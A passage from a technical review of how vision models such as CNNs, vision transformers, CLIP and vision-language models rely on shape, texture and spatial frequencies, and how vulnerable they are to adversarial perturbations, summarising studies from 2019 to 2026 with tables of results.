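Standard fine-tuning lowered shape bias by 13 to 17 points, but contrastive fine-tuning on the same photographs lowered it by less than 3, so the photographs alone are unlikely to be the cause. Tu and colleagues suggest that matching images to text helps preserve the preference for shape. Another possible explanation is that contrastive fine-tuning changes the encoder less. Comparing the two methods after they had changed the encoder by the same amount would help decide between these explanations.

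In the study by Vishniakov and colleagues, the base-size CLIP networks had a shape bias 7 to 13 points higher than the supervised networks, whose last training stage was on ImageNet. Standard fine-tuning on ImageNet can lower shape bias by that much on its own. CLIP's advantage may therefore come partly, or even mostly, from the lack of this last stage, and not only from training on captions instead of labels.

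However, ViT-22B had a high shape bias of 87% even after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Its size, its 4 billion training images or the details of its fine-tuning could explain the high score.

### Resolution and patch size

Tu and colleagues also compared seven pairs of CLIP networks fine-tuned on ImageNet at different resolutions. In every pair, the higher-resolution network's shape bias was 6 to 12 points lower. The largest ViT had a shape bias of 51% at 224 pixels and 42% at 336. The higher resolution made the networks up to 2 points more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs but 1 to 6 points less accurate on stylized ones.

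A larger input image can hold finer detail. A row of 384 pixels can contain up to 192 cycles, compared with 112 for a row of 224. The network may learn to use this detail because it helps with ordinary photographs. With 16-pixel patches, the grid also grows from 14 by 14 to 24 by 24, so each patch covers a smaller part of the object.

Patch size may also explain why, among CLIP networks trained on 80 million LAION images, ViT-L/14 had a shape bias 9 points lower than the smaller ViT-B/32. Tu and colleagues concluded that model size doesn't fully explain shape bias. But ViT-L/14 also had much smaller patches, and in the fine-tuning table above, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 differ by 10 points despite being nearly the same size. Smaller patches could therefore have outweighed a benefit from the larger network.

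One possible reason is the first layer. A 32×32-pixel colour patch contains 3,072 numbers, and ViT-B/32 turns it into a token of 768, so it has to discard some of the detail, unlike ViT-B/16, whose patches contain only 768 numbers. These comparisons don't test whether the discarded detail would have favoured texture.

Gavrikov and colleagues report another exception to the trend with model size. The shape bias of EVA-CLIP, a family of very large CLIP-like models, fell from about 62% with 5 billion parameters to 57% with 8 billion. The larger model took 448-pixel images, so resolution could again partly explain the drop.

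Higher resolution doesn't always increase texture bias. Before fine-tuning, OpenAI's 224-pixel and 336-pixel versions of ViT-L/14 both had a shape bias of about 60%. The effect may depend on what the network learns to do with the extra detail, and fine-tuning on ImageNet labels seems to encourage it to use texture.

### Changes during CLIP's training

Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, followed a single CLIP ViT-B/16 from random weights to its 65th epoch. The architecture, objective and dataset stay constant while the amount of training changes, so this design can show when the preference for shape develops, which comparing finished networks can't.

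They measured texture bias by checking whether each cue-conflict image was closer to a text naming its texture class or to one naming its shape class. To measure sensitivity to noise, they added Gaussian noise to images from CIFAR-100, a set of 32-pixel photographs, and recorded what share of its accuracy the network lost. To compare the network with people's judgements of image quality, they checked whether distortions that people rated as worse also changed the network's vectors more, relative to the original images.

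Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose throughout training. Texture bias, noise sensitivity and agreement with people's quality ratings all peaked early and then declined. Agreement with people had a correlation of 0.85 with texture bias and 0.84 with noise sensitivity. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues suggest that CLIP first learns local patterns and later moves towards more abstract, shape-based features, and that one underlying process drives all three changes.

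The network therefore became more like people by one measure and less like them by another. To recognise a dog in a noisy photograph, a network should give the noisy and clean versions similar vectors, but to match people's quality ratings it should give them different vectors, since people can see the noise. The decline in agreement with those ratings may therefore partly reflect the decline in noise sensitivity.

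The correlations are weak evidence of a shared cause, because any two measurements that peak early and then fall will correlate strongly across checkpoints of the same run, even if different processes drive them. The noise test also provides little evidence about fine detail, because 32-pixel images contain hardly any, even when enlarged for the network.

Textures can be coarse, so CLIP could prefer texture early in training and still learn low frequencies before high ones, as Wang and colleagues found a ResNet-18 did.

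### Multimodal models and the effect of prompts

Gavrikov and colleagues also tested vision-language models. They asked each model either to pick one of 16 categories or to give a short description, which a separate language model matched to a category. Most had a higher shape bias than CLIP's ViT-L/14 (60%), the encoder many of them use, but none reached the human level of 96%. The table gives some of the scores in percent. The models date from 2023 and early 2024.

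| Model | Multiple choice | Description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V (preview) | 47.9 | 53.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 61.4 | 61.4 |
| Qwen-VL Max | 62.4 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 64.1 | 63.2 |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 73.8 | 67.7 |

GPT-4V's low score depends partly on the scoring method. About 60% of its descriptions named none of the 16 categories, but the matching procedure still assigned each of these descriptions to a category. When they were excluded, GPT-4V's shape bias was 62.9%.

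The language model affects whether a vision-language model relies on shape or texture. The vision-language models' shape biases ranged from 9.5 points below to 7.4 points above those of their own encoders. Using a larger language model did not consistently raise shape bias. In three models, Gavrikov and colleagues also examined the probabilities of the multiple-choice answers. These models assigned nearly all the probability to one cue, even though the encoder's output seems to contain information about both.

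Prompts can change a model's shape bias without retraining. Asking a model to identify the "texture" lowered its shape bias, while asking for the "shape" usually made less difference, perhaps because the models already favoured shape. An automated search for effective prompts, using a language model, varied the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 from 49% to 72% with little change in accuracy. The search used the test images themselves, so it doesn't show how well these prompts would work on new images. In the original cue-conflict study, asking people to name the texture also lowered their shape bias, from 96% to about 70%.

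Changing the image had a much larger effect. When Gavrikov and colleagues added strong Gaussian noise to the images, InternVL-Chat 1.1 reached a shape bias of 91.7%, higher than ViT-22B's 87%. When they instead cut the images into a 28 by 28 grid and shuffled the pieces, its shape bias fell to 6.1%. Both changes reduced accuracy. The model's weights stayed the same, so a very high shape bias can simply mean that the texture has become hard to recognise.

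They then compared low and high frequencies instead of shape and texture. Each of 1,200 greyscale images combined the lowest 30% of one photograph's frequency components with the highest 70% of those from a photograph of a different category. Among answers that matched either category, 52.4% of LLaVA-NeXT 7B's and 34.5% of InternVL-Chat 1.1's matched the low-frequency one. Changing the prompt shifted these figures by a few percentage points at most.

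The score depends on where one divides the spectrum, so 50% isn't a natural neutral point, and comparing the two models is more informative. InternVL-Chat 1.1 had the higher shape bias in the multiple-choice test (68.3% versus 59.2%), but it relied more on high frequencies when the two bands conflicted.

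## 2021 to 2026: adversarial perturbations across architectures and training methods

A network with a high shape bias can still rely on patterns that people can't see. Adversarial perturbations, small changes designed to make a network misclassify an image, test for this reliance more directly. In these tests, plain vision transformers were less vulnerable than convolutional networks to high-frequency perturbations, but not to low-frequency ones. Neither larger models nor larger datasets have made ordinary networks robust.

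### Predictive features that people cannot see

A change too faint to notice can switch a network's answer from "dog" to "cat". This shows that the network is sensitive to faint patterns, but it may not use them to classify ordinary photographs, since the change could exploit a quirk unrelated to dogs or cats. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes often contain features that do predict the category.

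They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two categories, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if this stays true after the most harmful small change *δ*:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

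A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second.

To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training photograph slightly so that a trained network assigned it to a different category, then labelled it with that category. A person would see, for example, a dog labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures still classified unaltered test photographs well. The faint changes were essentially the only connection between the pictures and their labels, so the changes to pictures labelled "cat" must have contained patterns that also occur in photographs of real cats.

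According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), research groups that had doubted this result later replicated and extended it. But Ilyas and colleagues also mention adversarial perturbations, constructed by another researcher, that contain no such imperceptible features. So vulnerability to small changes is good evidence, but not proof, that a network relies on them.

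### Frequencies that fool each architecture

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) attacked publicly available networks on 1,000 ImageNet images. In one test, the attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.005, or about 1.3 grey levels out of 255, assuming the usual scale of 0 to 1.

They then split each perturbation by frequency and added only one part to the image. The low part contained waves below about 16 cycles per image in both directions, and the high part contained waves above that in both directions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

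| Network | No attack | Low part | High part | Whole perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6 | 64.7 | 50.6 | 10.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 60.3 | 44.0 | 6.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2 | 58.3 | 56.6 | 9.9 |
| ViT-B/16 with ResNet layers first | 84.0 | 80.4 | 16.0 | 2.3 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6 | 62.7 | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| ResNet-50 pretrained on 940 million images | 81.2 | 73.7 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 77.9 | 14.4 | 2.6 |

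The high-frequency part of the perturbation lowered ResNet50-32x4d's accuracy by 70 points and ViT-B's by 32. The low-frequency part lowered accuracy by about 15 points for both models and by 21 for ViT-L, more than for any of the convolutional networks. The transformers were thus much less vulnerable than the convolutional networks to high-frequency perturbations, but no less vulnerable to low-frequency ones.

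These figures don't show how well each network would withstand an attack designed for one band. Shao and colleagues searched for a perturbation over all frequencies and filtered it afterwards. If a ResNet is easiest to fool at high frequencies, the search will produce little low-frequency perturbation, and the low-frequency part will look harmless. The split also leaves out components that are high-frequency in one direction and low-frequency in the other, about a quarter of the total. This may be one reason the whole perturbation did so much more damage than either part.

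Self-attention alone doesn't explain the transformers' advantage. Under a stronger set of attacks, with perturbations limited to 0.001, ViT-B kept 39.8% accuracy and ResNet50-32x4d 13.2%, but Swin-S kept only 7.9%. As the table shows, putting ResNet layers in front of a ViT also made it far more vulnerable at high frequencies. Both results fit the earlier finding that Swin uses high frequencies better than a plain ViT. The networks also had different training recipes, and in the earlier matched comparison, changing the activation function closed the gap between adversarially trained networks.

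Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, suspected that standard attacks favour transformers because they mostly disturb high frequencies. They compared ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 with ViT-B, ViT-L, DeiT-S and Swin-B. Besides changing pixels directly, they changed either the strength of the waves that make up an image or their positions, known as their phase. They measured the size of the change in decibels:

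$$\text{PSNR} = -20 \log_{10} r$$

Here *r* is the root-mean-square change in pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. The typical change is 2.6 grey levels at 40 decibels and 0.8 at 50, so a higher decibel value means a fainter change.

Pixel changes fooled the ResNets most effectively, while phase changes worked best against the ViTs and Swin-B. When the changes were large enough to succeed often, the transformers were more vulnerable than the ResNets to changes in phase or strength. With fainter changes, above about 45 to 50 decibels, the ViTs and DeiT-S resisted those attacks about as well as the ResNets, and all the transformers resisted pixel changes better than the ResNets did.

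The phase changes that fooled ResNet-50 distorted mainly high frequencies, while those that fooled the other models shown distorted mainly low ones. The method is biased towards low frequencies, because shifting a wave alters the image in proportion to the wave's strength, and low-frequency waves are the strongest in photographs. The difference between the networks is more convincing because the distortion for ResNet-50 was mostly high-frequency despite this bias.

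Kim and colleagues also restricted the phase changes to one frequency band. Changing only the highest frequencies was more effective than changing all of them for ResNet-50, but was the least effective option for ViT-B. The unrestricted search could have found the same high-frequency changes for ResNet-50, so it evidently missed some of the best perturbations. The measured vulnerabilities therefore depend partly on how well the search worked for each network.

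In another test, which involved no attack, they combined the amplitudes of one photograph with the phases of another. ViT-B assigned 33.9% of the resulting images to the category of the photograph that supplied the phases, compared with 2.0% for ResNet-50. Phase determines where edges and shapes appear, so this is consistent with the transformers' greater reliance on layout. However, ViT-B was pretrained on a larger dataset, which may explain some of the difference.

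Later work mostly finds the same pattern. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports that perturbations against ViT-B, Swin-B and DeiT-B on CIFAR-10 did most of their damage at low and middle frequencies. In *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection* (2024), perturbations against CLIP-based detectors of AI-generated images lay at medium-low frequencies, while those against convolutional detectors lay at medium-high frequencies. One convolutional detector was an exception, so training may matter too.

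So transformers are less vulnerable to the faintest changes, which are the most relevant to imperceptible features. Their weakness lies partly in low-frequency changes, which people can often see. *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) excluded low-frequency changes from its attacks for that reason.

### Features that depend on the training method

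Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* whether the faint features that help a supervised classifier also help networks trained in other ways. They built altered versions of CIFAR-10 and the 200-category Tiny-ImageNet. For each training photograph, they adjusted an unrelated photograph until a trained network produced similar internal features for both.

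When that network had been trained normally, the adjusted picture still looked like the unrelated photograph or noise, with only a faint pattern connecting it to its label. When the network had been trained adversarially, the picture contained visible features of the right category. Li and colleagues then trained new networks on each kind of picture, using labels, SimCLR, MAE or a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, and tested each network's features with a linear probe.

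The table shows some of the Tiny-ImageNet results. Each figure is the network's accuracy as a percentage of what the same training method achieved with ordinary photographs.

| Training method | Visible features | Faint features |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 88.0 | 64.5 |
| Contrastive (SimCLR) | 77.5 | 7.4 |
| Diffusion | 86.1 | 14.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the contrastive network reached 79.1% accuracy with visible features and 43.3% with faint ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the faint features are shortcuts specific to one training method. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in the training images of one category so that a network learns to associate the pattern with that category.

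Comparing the features that Ilyas and colleagues found to a planted pattern goes too far, because those features help a network classify new, unaltered photographs and a planted pattern doesn't. Li and colleagues count a feature as truly useful only if it works for several training methods, which is a stricter standard than requiring it to predict the category.

The test also puts the faint features at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues limited the faint changes in CIFAR-10 to about 2 grey levels per pixel value on average, but set no limit on the changes that added visible features. A network trained without labels gains little by learning a faint pattern when the rest of the picture shows something else. MAE, for example, reduces its error far more by getting the visible content right. The faint features may therefore predict the category even though these methods don't learn them.

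Architecture may also explain some of the results. The supervised and contrastive networks were both ResNets, but MAE used a ViT and the diffusion model used a U-Net. Shao and colleagues found that perturbations made for convolutional networks rarely fool ViTs, so a ViT might make poor use of a ResNet's faint features however the ViT was trained.

Networks trained without labels also learn imperceptible features. Li and colleagues extracted such features from a contrastive network on CIFAR-10 and trained new networks on them. Contrastive training reached 60.0% accuracy, compared with 18.7% for supervised training and 10.1% for MAE, where random guessing gives 10%. Changing the training method seems to replace some imperceptible features with others.

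The separation between training methods isn't complete, however, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. When they attacked a network through the full contrastive objective, its classification accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack, which pushed the network's features away from those of the original image, lowered accuracy to 33.2%, and attacking the classification directly lowered it to 0.8%. Some of the apparent separation therefore came from details of the contrastive objective, such as its augmentations.

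They also question Ilyas and colleagues' finding that removing faint features from the data is enough to make a network robust. Under changes of up to 4 grey levels, networks trained on the pictures with visible features were only 3.5% accurate after supervised training and 0.2% accurate after contrastive training. This suggests that the way a network learns can make it vulnerable even when its training images mostly contain visible features.

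Self-supervised training may still improve robustness somewhat. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports that self-supervised networks were more robust than supervised ones on ImageNet, but not at outlining or locating objects. The effect of architecture depended on the training method. A ViT was less robust than a ResNet when both were trained with MoCo v3, but more robust when both were trained with DINO, a predecessor of DINOv2.

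### Attacks on the parts people use

Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, tested 283 networks to see how vulnerability changes as accuracy improves. For 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they searched for the smallest change to the image that altered each network's answer. They correlated these changes with maps of the parts of each photograph that people find useful for recognising the object, such as an animal's face.

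Fooling more accurate networks took larger perturbations, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between accuracy and perturbation size. But the perturbations for more accurate networks also overlapped less with human maps, which mark the parts of an image that people use. The correlation between accuracy and this overlap was −0.53. The correlation between the perturbations and the human maps was 0.38 for MixNet-L, a convolutional network with 79.0% accuracy. It was −0.15 for a giant EVA transformer with 89.6% accuracy, so those perturbations fell slightly more on parts that people consider unimportant. Across all the networks, ViTs needed larger perturbations than convolutional networks, but their perturbations overlapped less with the human maps.

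This is some evidence that more accurate networks are sensitive to different information than people are, but the maps show only where that information is in the image, not its spatial frequency. A network could be sensitive to fine detail on the face or to coarse shading in the background.

The increase in the size of the changes may be partly an artefact. Linsley and colleagues used only three steps to search for each perturbation, compared with 40 in the main tests by Shao and colleagues, and a short search may miss harder-to-find weaknesses. Larger images can also inflate the score, because it adds up squared changes over all pixels. Changing every pixel by the same amount gives a score 1.5 times as high at 336 pixels, the EVA model's input size, as at 224. Image size can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation was 0.72 when Linsley and colleagues limited the largest change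 to any pixel instead.

Training can change both results. Linsley and colleagues trained some networks to be most sensitive to the parts of an image that people use. Attacks on these networks overlapped more with those parts than attacks on any other network did. Fooling a ResNet-50 trained this way took changes averaging 14.7 on their scale. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 required 24.0, but was 14 points less accurate on ImageNet.

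### Large encoders without adversarial training

CLIP encoders trained on hundreds of millions of images still fail under small adversarial perturbations. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports scores under attack of 0.0 to 0.6 for ordinary CLIP ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, and up to 45 for adversarially fine-tuned versions. *LORE* (2025) also describes the robustness of an ordinary CLIP ViT-B/32 as negligible.

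Vision-language models inherit this weakness. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026), LLaVA with its original CLIP encoder failed almost completely when an attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels.

These failures are compatible with the trend that Linsley and colleagues found. If the smallest change that fools a network rises from 0.2 to 0.6 grey levels, the network tolerates changes three times as large, but an attack that can change pixels by 4 grey levels will still nearly always succeed. In their experiment, the search found a successful change for every image and network.

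Smaller-scale comparisons don't consistently favour larger models either. Kim and colleagues found that ViT-L and ResNet-152 were more robust than ViT-B and ResNet-50 under every attack, but Shao and colleagues found that ViT-S was more robust than ViT-B. More training data also had mixed effects. Under the attacks limited to 0.001, the ResNet-50 pretrained on 940 million images kept 8.1% accuracy, while ResNet50-32x4d, which had no pretraining, kept 13.2%. Kim and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K made ViT-B more robust to larger changes but less robust to the smallest ones.

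Researchers disagree about which frequencies make large models vulnerable. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports that attacks on CLIP depend on middle and high frequencies and that low-frequency attacks are inefficient. But in *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), attacks on vision-language models succeeded 79% of the time with low frequencies alone and 82% with high frequencies alone. This suggests that filtering out high frequencies wouldn't make these models safe. The similar success rates don't show that the models are equally sensitive to both bands, because the attacks may have differed in strength, and a strong enough attack can succeed in any band.

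Large models have become more robust when their training included adversarial images. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) used such images from the start of CLIP's pretraining, which made CLIP much more robust and preserved its ability to recognise new categories. Vision-language models that used the encoder also benefited. But short adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet greatly reduced CLIP's performance on ordinary images. Scale may still help when combined with adversarial training. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that encoders adversarially pretrained on large sets of captioned images kept CLIP-like performance across many tasks, and that robust encoders trained only on ImageNet-sized data were harder to adapt to language.

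## 2023 to 2025: shape bias checked against direct frequency measurements

Neither shape bias nor an adversarial attack identifies the frequencies a network needs to recognise an object. Between 2023 and 2025, several groups measured shape bias and frequency use in the same networks, including 48 that shared one architecture. Networks with a higher shape bias tended to cope better without high frequencies, with large exceptions. Some training methods raised both shape bias and the ability to use high frequencies.

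### Masking one octave at a time

Subramanian and colleagues used critical band masking, which Harvey Fletcher developed to study hearing. The method adds noise to one frequency band at a time to find which bands the observer needs.

The researchers converted ImageNet photographs to greyscale and reduced the contrast to 20%, which left room to add strong noise without pushing pixels past black or white. The noise filled one of seven octave-wide bands, centred at 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image, and had a standard deviation of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16. Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted about 1,100 of these images into 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck. The people could look at each image for as long as they liked.

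For each band, Subramanian and colleagues found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%. They turned it into a sensitivity score, from 0 if even the strongest noise left accuracy above 50% to 4 if the weakest noise was enough. Then they fitted a bell curve to the seven scores:

$$f(x) = A\, e^{-(x-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

Here *x* is the number of octaves above the lowest band, so it runs from 0 to 6. The curve peaks at *x* = *μ*, and the centre of the channel is 1.75 × 2^*μ* cycles per image, or 28 when *μ* = 4.

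The bandwidth is the width of the curve at half its height. The curve falls to *A*/2 at a distance of *σ*√(ln 4) on either side of the peak, so the bandwidth is 2*σ*√(ln 4), or about 2.35*σ*. With *σ* = 0.85, the channel is 2 octaves wide, so a channel centred at 28 cycles per image runs from 14 to 56. The peak noise sensitivity is 2^(*A* − 4), which is 1 when *A* = 4 and halves each time *A* drops by 1.

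### Channels in people and networks

The human channel was 1 octave wide, from 28 to 56 cycles per image. Earlier masking studies had found channels of similar width for letters and simple striped patterns. Photographs contain objects and features of many sizes, so Subramanian and colleagues had expected people to use a wider range of frequencies.

All the networks had wider channels. The main text gives widths ranging from 2.30 octaves for ViT-B to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The supplement's fitted values, however, put ViT-B/16 at about 3.5 octaves and assign the width of 2.3 to EfficientNet-L2, a very large convolutional network. The supplement also lists the ResNet-50 with the 5.98-octave width among the networks excluded for scoring below 50% without noise. The table below uses the supplement's values.

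| Observer | Width (octaves) | Centre (cycles per image) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.0 | 40 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 2.3 | 32 |
| ViT-L/16 | 3.0 | 33 |
| ViT-B/16 | 3.5 | 34 |
| ViT-S/16 | 4.2 | 36 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.0 | 39 |
| ResNet-50 pretrained on about a billion images | 4.0 | 39 |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylized images | 3.7 | 34 |
| ResNet-50 with moderate adversarial training | 6.4 | 30 |

On either set of figures, no architecture or kind of pretraining gave a network a channel as narrow as the human one. But the networks' channels were not centred at higher frequencies than the human channel. ResNet-50's channel has almost the same centre as the human one and runs from about 10 to 156 cycles per image, so noise disrupts it at both coarser and finer scales than those that affect people. In this test, "high-frequency bias" therefore describes only half of the difference between networks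 and people.

The vision transformers' channels get narrower as the networks get larger, but this is weak evidence that scale helps, because the standard errors for ViT-S and ViT-B are about 0.7 octaves each, as large as the difference between them. Pretraining on a billion images made no difference to ResNet-50's fitted channel, but the test could easily have missed a small difference. Each band has only five possible scores, each based on about 30 images per noise level, and ResNet-101 got the same fitted values as the two ResNet-50s.

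The 1-octave width for people is also less precise than it looks. The fitted human curve has a height of about 2 at 28 and 56 cycles and almost zero in the other five bands. Many bell curves would fit that pattern nearly as well, including one with a peak of 3 and a width of 1.3 octaves, and one with a peak of 8 and a width of 0.7 octaves. When Subramanian and colleagues fitted a curve to each person separately, the average width was 1.43 octaves.

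The same problem distorts the peak sensitivity, which is 1.00 for people and 0.71 for ResNet-50. The human peak is so high only because the fitted curve rises steeply between two bands, where there are no measurements. At 28 and 56 cycles, the fitted curves show that weaker noise disturbs ResNet-50 than people, with thresholds at noise strengths of about 0.03 and 0.08 respectively. The finding that networks are sensitive to a wider range of noise is much more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the exact shape of the human curve.

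### Channel width and shape bias

Networks with narrower channels had a higher shape bias. Bandwidth alone explained 29% of the variance in shape bias across the 76 networks, and the channel's bandwidth, centre and peak sensitivity together explained 51%.

A third factor may also explain the correlation. The most shape-biased groups were vision transformers and scaled-up convolutional networks, so they differed from the rest in architecture, size or training data. A better comparison keeps the architecture the same and changes only the training. Training ResNet-50 on stylized images raises its shape bias from about 20% to 81% but narrows its channel only from 4.0 to 3.7 octaves, a change well within measurement error.

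Subramanian and colleagues also report that the three channel properties explain 66% of the variance in robustness among adversarially trained networks. This is weak evidence, because there were at most ten such networks and a model with three predictors can fit ten points quite well by chance. The attack was also unusually strong, changing pixel values by up to 0.1, or about 25 of the usual 256 grey levels. With a more common limit of 4 grey levels, the correlation between bandwidth and robustness in these networks was no longer significant.

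### Adversarial training widens the channel

Adversarial training widened ResNet-50's channel at all but the smallest amount. In the supplement's figures, the channel was about 4.5 octaves wide with no adversarial training, 3.9 with a very small amount, 4.9 with more, and 6.4 with more still. One might expect the channel to narrow instead if networks with narrow channels are more like people and adversarial training raises shape bias.

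This seems to conflict with a 2023 study in *PLOS Computational Biology* by Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues, which found that adversarially robust networks rely mainly on low frequencies. Subramanian and colleagues consider the two results compatible because the networks' channels are centred on fairly low frequencies and adversarial training only widens them. But this widening extends the channels towards both higher and lower frequencies, which is different from a shift towards low ones.

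A better explanation is that masking measures sensitivity to noise, while filtering measures reliance on high frequencies. A network could recognise every object from its coarse layout and still fail when fine noise disturbs the network's features.

Reduced contrast may add to the effect. *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on the test images that Geirhos and colleagues had used with people. The networks included several ResNets and XCiT, a family of vision transformers. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the shape class counted as correct for cue-conflict images.

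| Observer | Cue conflict | High-pass | Low-pass | Changed contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.4 | 33.7 | 39.0 | 83.6 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 43.1 | 30.7 | 38.5 | 29.3 |
| XCiT-S12 | 25.6 | 69.8 | 46.7 | 98.9 |
| XCiT-S12, adversarial | 46.8 | 37.0 | 39.8 | 47.6 |
| People | 77.6 | 46.4 | 56.1 | 66.1 |

Adversarial training made both networks much worse at recognising images with changed contrast. The masking test uses images at 20% contrast, so an adversarially trained network starts with a weak signal, and modest noise in almost any band may push its accuracy below 50%. Its channel would then look wide even if the network had no special sensitivity to distant frequencies.

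The table also shows that a rise in shape recognition can be a poor guide to which frequencies a network uses. After adversarial training, both networks chose the shape class far more often but became worse at recognising high-pass images, which keep only fine detail. Neither became better at recognising low-pass images, which keep only coarse detail, and XCiT became clearly worse at it.

Without adversarial training, XCiT recognised twice as many high-pass images as ResNet-50, a network of about the same size, and many more than people did. Bai, Yuan and colleagues found the opposite for ViT-B. XCiT and ResNet-50 had different training recipes, so the difference may not come from XCiT's architecture, but the result shows that transformers aren't always poor at using high frequencies.

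### 48 networks with one architecture

Gavrikov and Keuper, in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), argue that architectural differences may have produced many of the correlations in earlier studies. To rule this out, they compared 48 unmodified ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet without extra photographs. The networks differ only in how they were trained, for example in augmentation, adversarial training or the use of a contrastive objective.

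Gavrikov and Keuper measured frequency use by applying low-pass and high-pass filters to the test images at cutoffs of about 11, 22, 33 and 44 cycles per image in each direction. A network's low-frequency score is its average accuracy on the four low-pass versions divided by its accuracy on unfiltered images. Its high-frequency score is the same ratio for the high-pass versions.

They also repeated the masking test with all 50,000 ImageNet validation images at every noise level and all 1,000 categories. They measured each network's accuracy relative to its own accuracy without noise, because otherwise a network that starts below 50% seems to fail in every band. Without this adjustment, the bell curve for the original ResNet-50 came out 11,295 octaves wide.

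The supplement to *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* lists the results for every network. The table gives the results for six of these networks, with the two frequency scores as percentages.

| Training | Shape bias (%) | Low-frequency score | High-frequency score | Channel width (octaves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 21 | 63 | 1 | 5.7 |
| Stylized images only | 81 | 56 | 4 | 4.4 |
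| Strong adversarial training | 69 | 78 | 0 | 7.9 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 52 | 84 | 9 | 4.7 |
| MoCo v3 | 33 | 56 | 1 | 4.7 |
| Newer torchvision recipe | 17 | 66 | 1 | 3.9 |

Across all 48 networks, shape bias and the low-frequency score had a rank correlation of 0.66, but one does not reliably predict the other. The network trained on stylized images had nearly four times the shape bias of the original network but a lower low-frequency score. The contrastive network, MoCo v3, also had a higher shape bias and a lower low-frequency score.

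Channel width doesn't track shape bias here either. The adversarially trained network has a high shape bias and the widest channel of the six, while the newer recipe produced the narrowest channel and the lowest shape bias. (The main text describes the channels of adversarially trained networks as the narrowest, but the supplement's figures show the opposite, which matches Subramanian and colleagues' finding.) A channel of 7.9 octaves is wider than the range the seven bands cover, so it means only that the network was about equally sensitive across that range.

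The low-frequency score also needs careful reading because it is accuracy on low-pass images divided by accuracy on unfiltered images. Strong adversarial training lowered accuracy on unfiltered images from 76% to 56%, so a score of 78 means about 44% accuracy on low-pass images, compared with about 48% for the original network. The adversarially trained network loses less accuracy when high frequencies are removed, but it still recognises fewer of the filtered images. Milder adversarial training raised accuracy on low-pass images to about 53%, so moderate amounts seem to improve the use of low frequencies.

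Gavrikov and Keuper then tested whether shape bias, the frequency scores or the channel predict how well a network generalizes to four kinds of test: photographs similar to the training set, damaged or unusually difficult photographs, drawings and other artistic versions, and adversarial attacks. No single measure predicted performance on all four. Networks with a higher shape bias were less accurate on ordinary photographs. Networks with a higher low-frequency score were more robust to adversarial attacks, but the score had no clear relationship to performance on the other tests across the whole set of networks. A check on a smaller group of ViT-B/16 networks gave similar results.

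The most surprising result was that networks able to recognise some high-pass images did better on ordinary photographs, damaged photographs and artistic versions, and worse only against adversarial attacks. The benefit came with a very slight ability, since most high-frequency scores were 3 or lower, and it levelled off quickly. Part of the correlation may reflect adversarial training, which reduces the high-frequency score to almost zero and also lowers ordinary accuracy. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that the networks may have learned frequency patterns specific to the dataset, although they think it unlikely that so many different test sets share the same ones.

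Still, the result suggests that using high frequencies is not always a defect. This is consistent with the 2022 finding that ViT-B became more accurate when it was trained to make better use of fine detail.

Garity, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models*, seem to report the reverse, that more accurate networks rely on lower frequencies. They tested over 150 networks with attribution methods, which produce a heatmap of how much each pixel matters to the network's answer. They applied a Fourier transform to the heatmaps and calculated the average frequency:

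$$\Lambda = \sum_{\omega} \bar{E}(\omega)\,\omega$$

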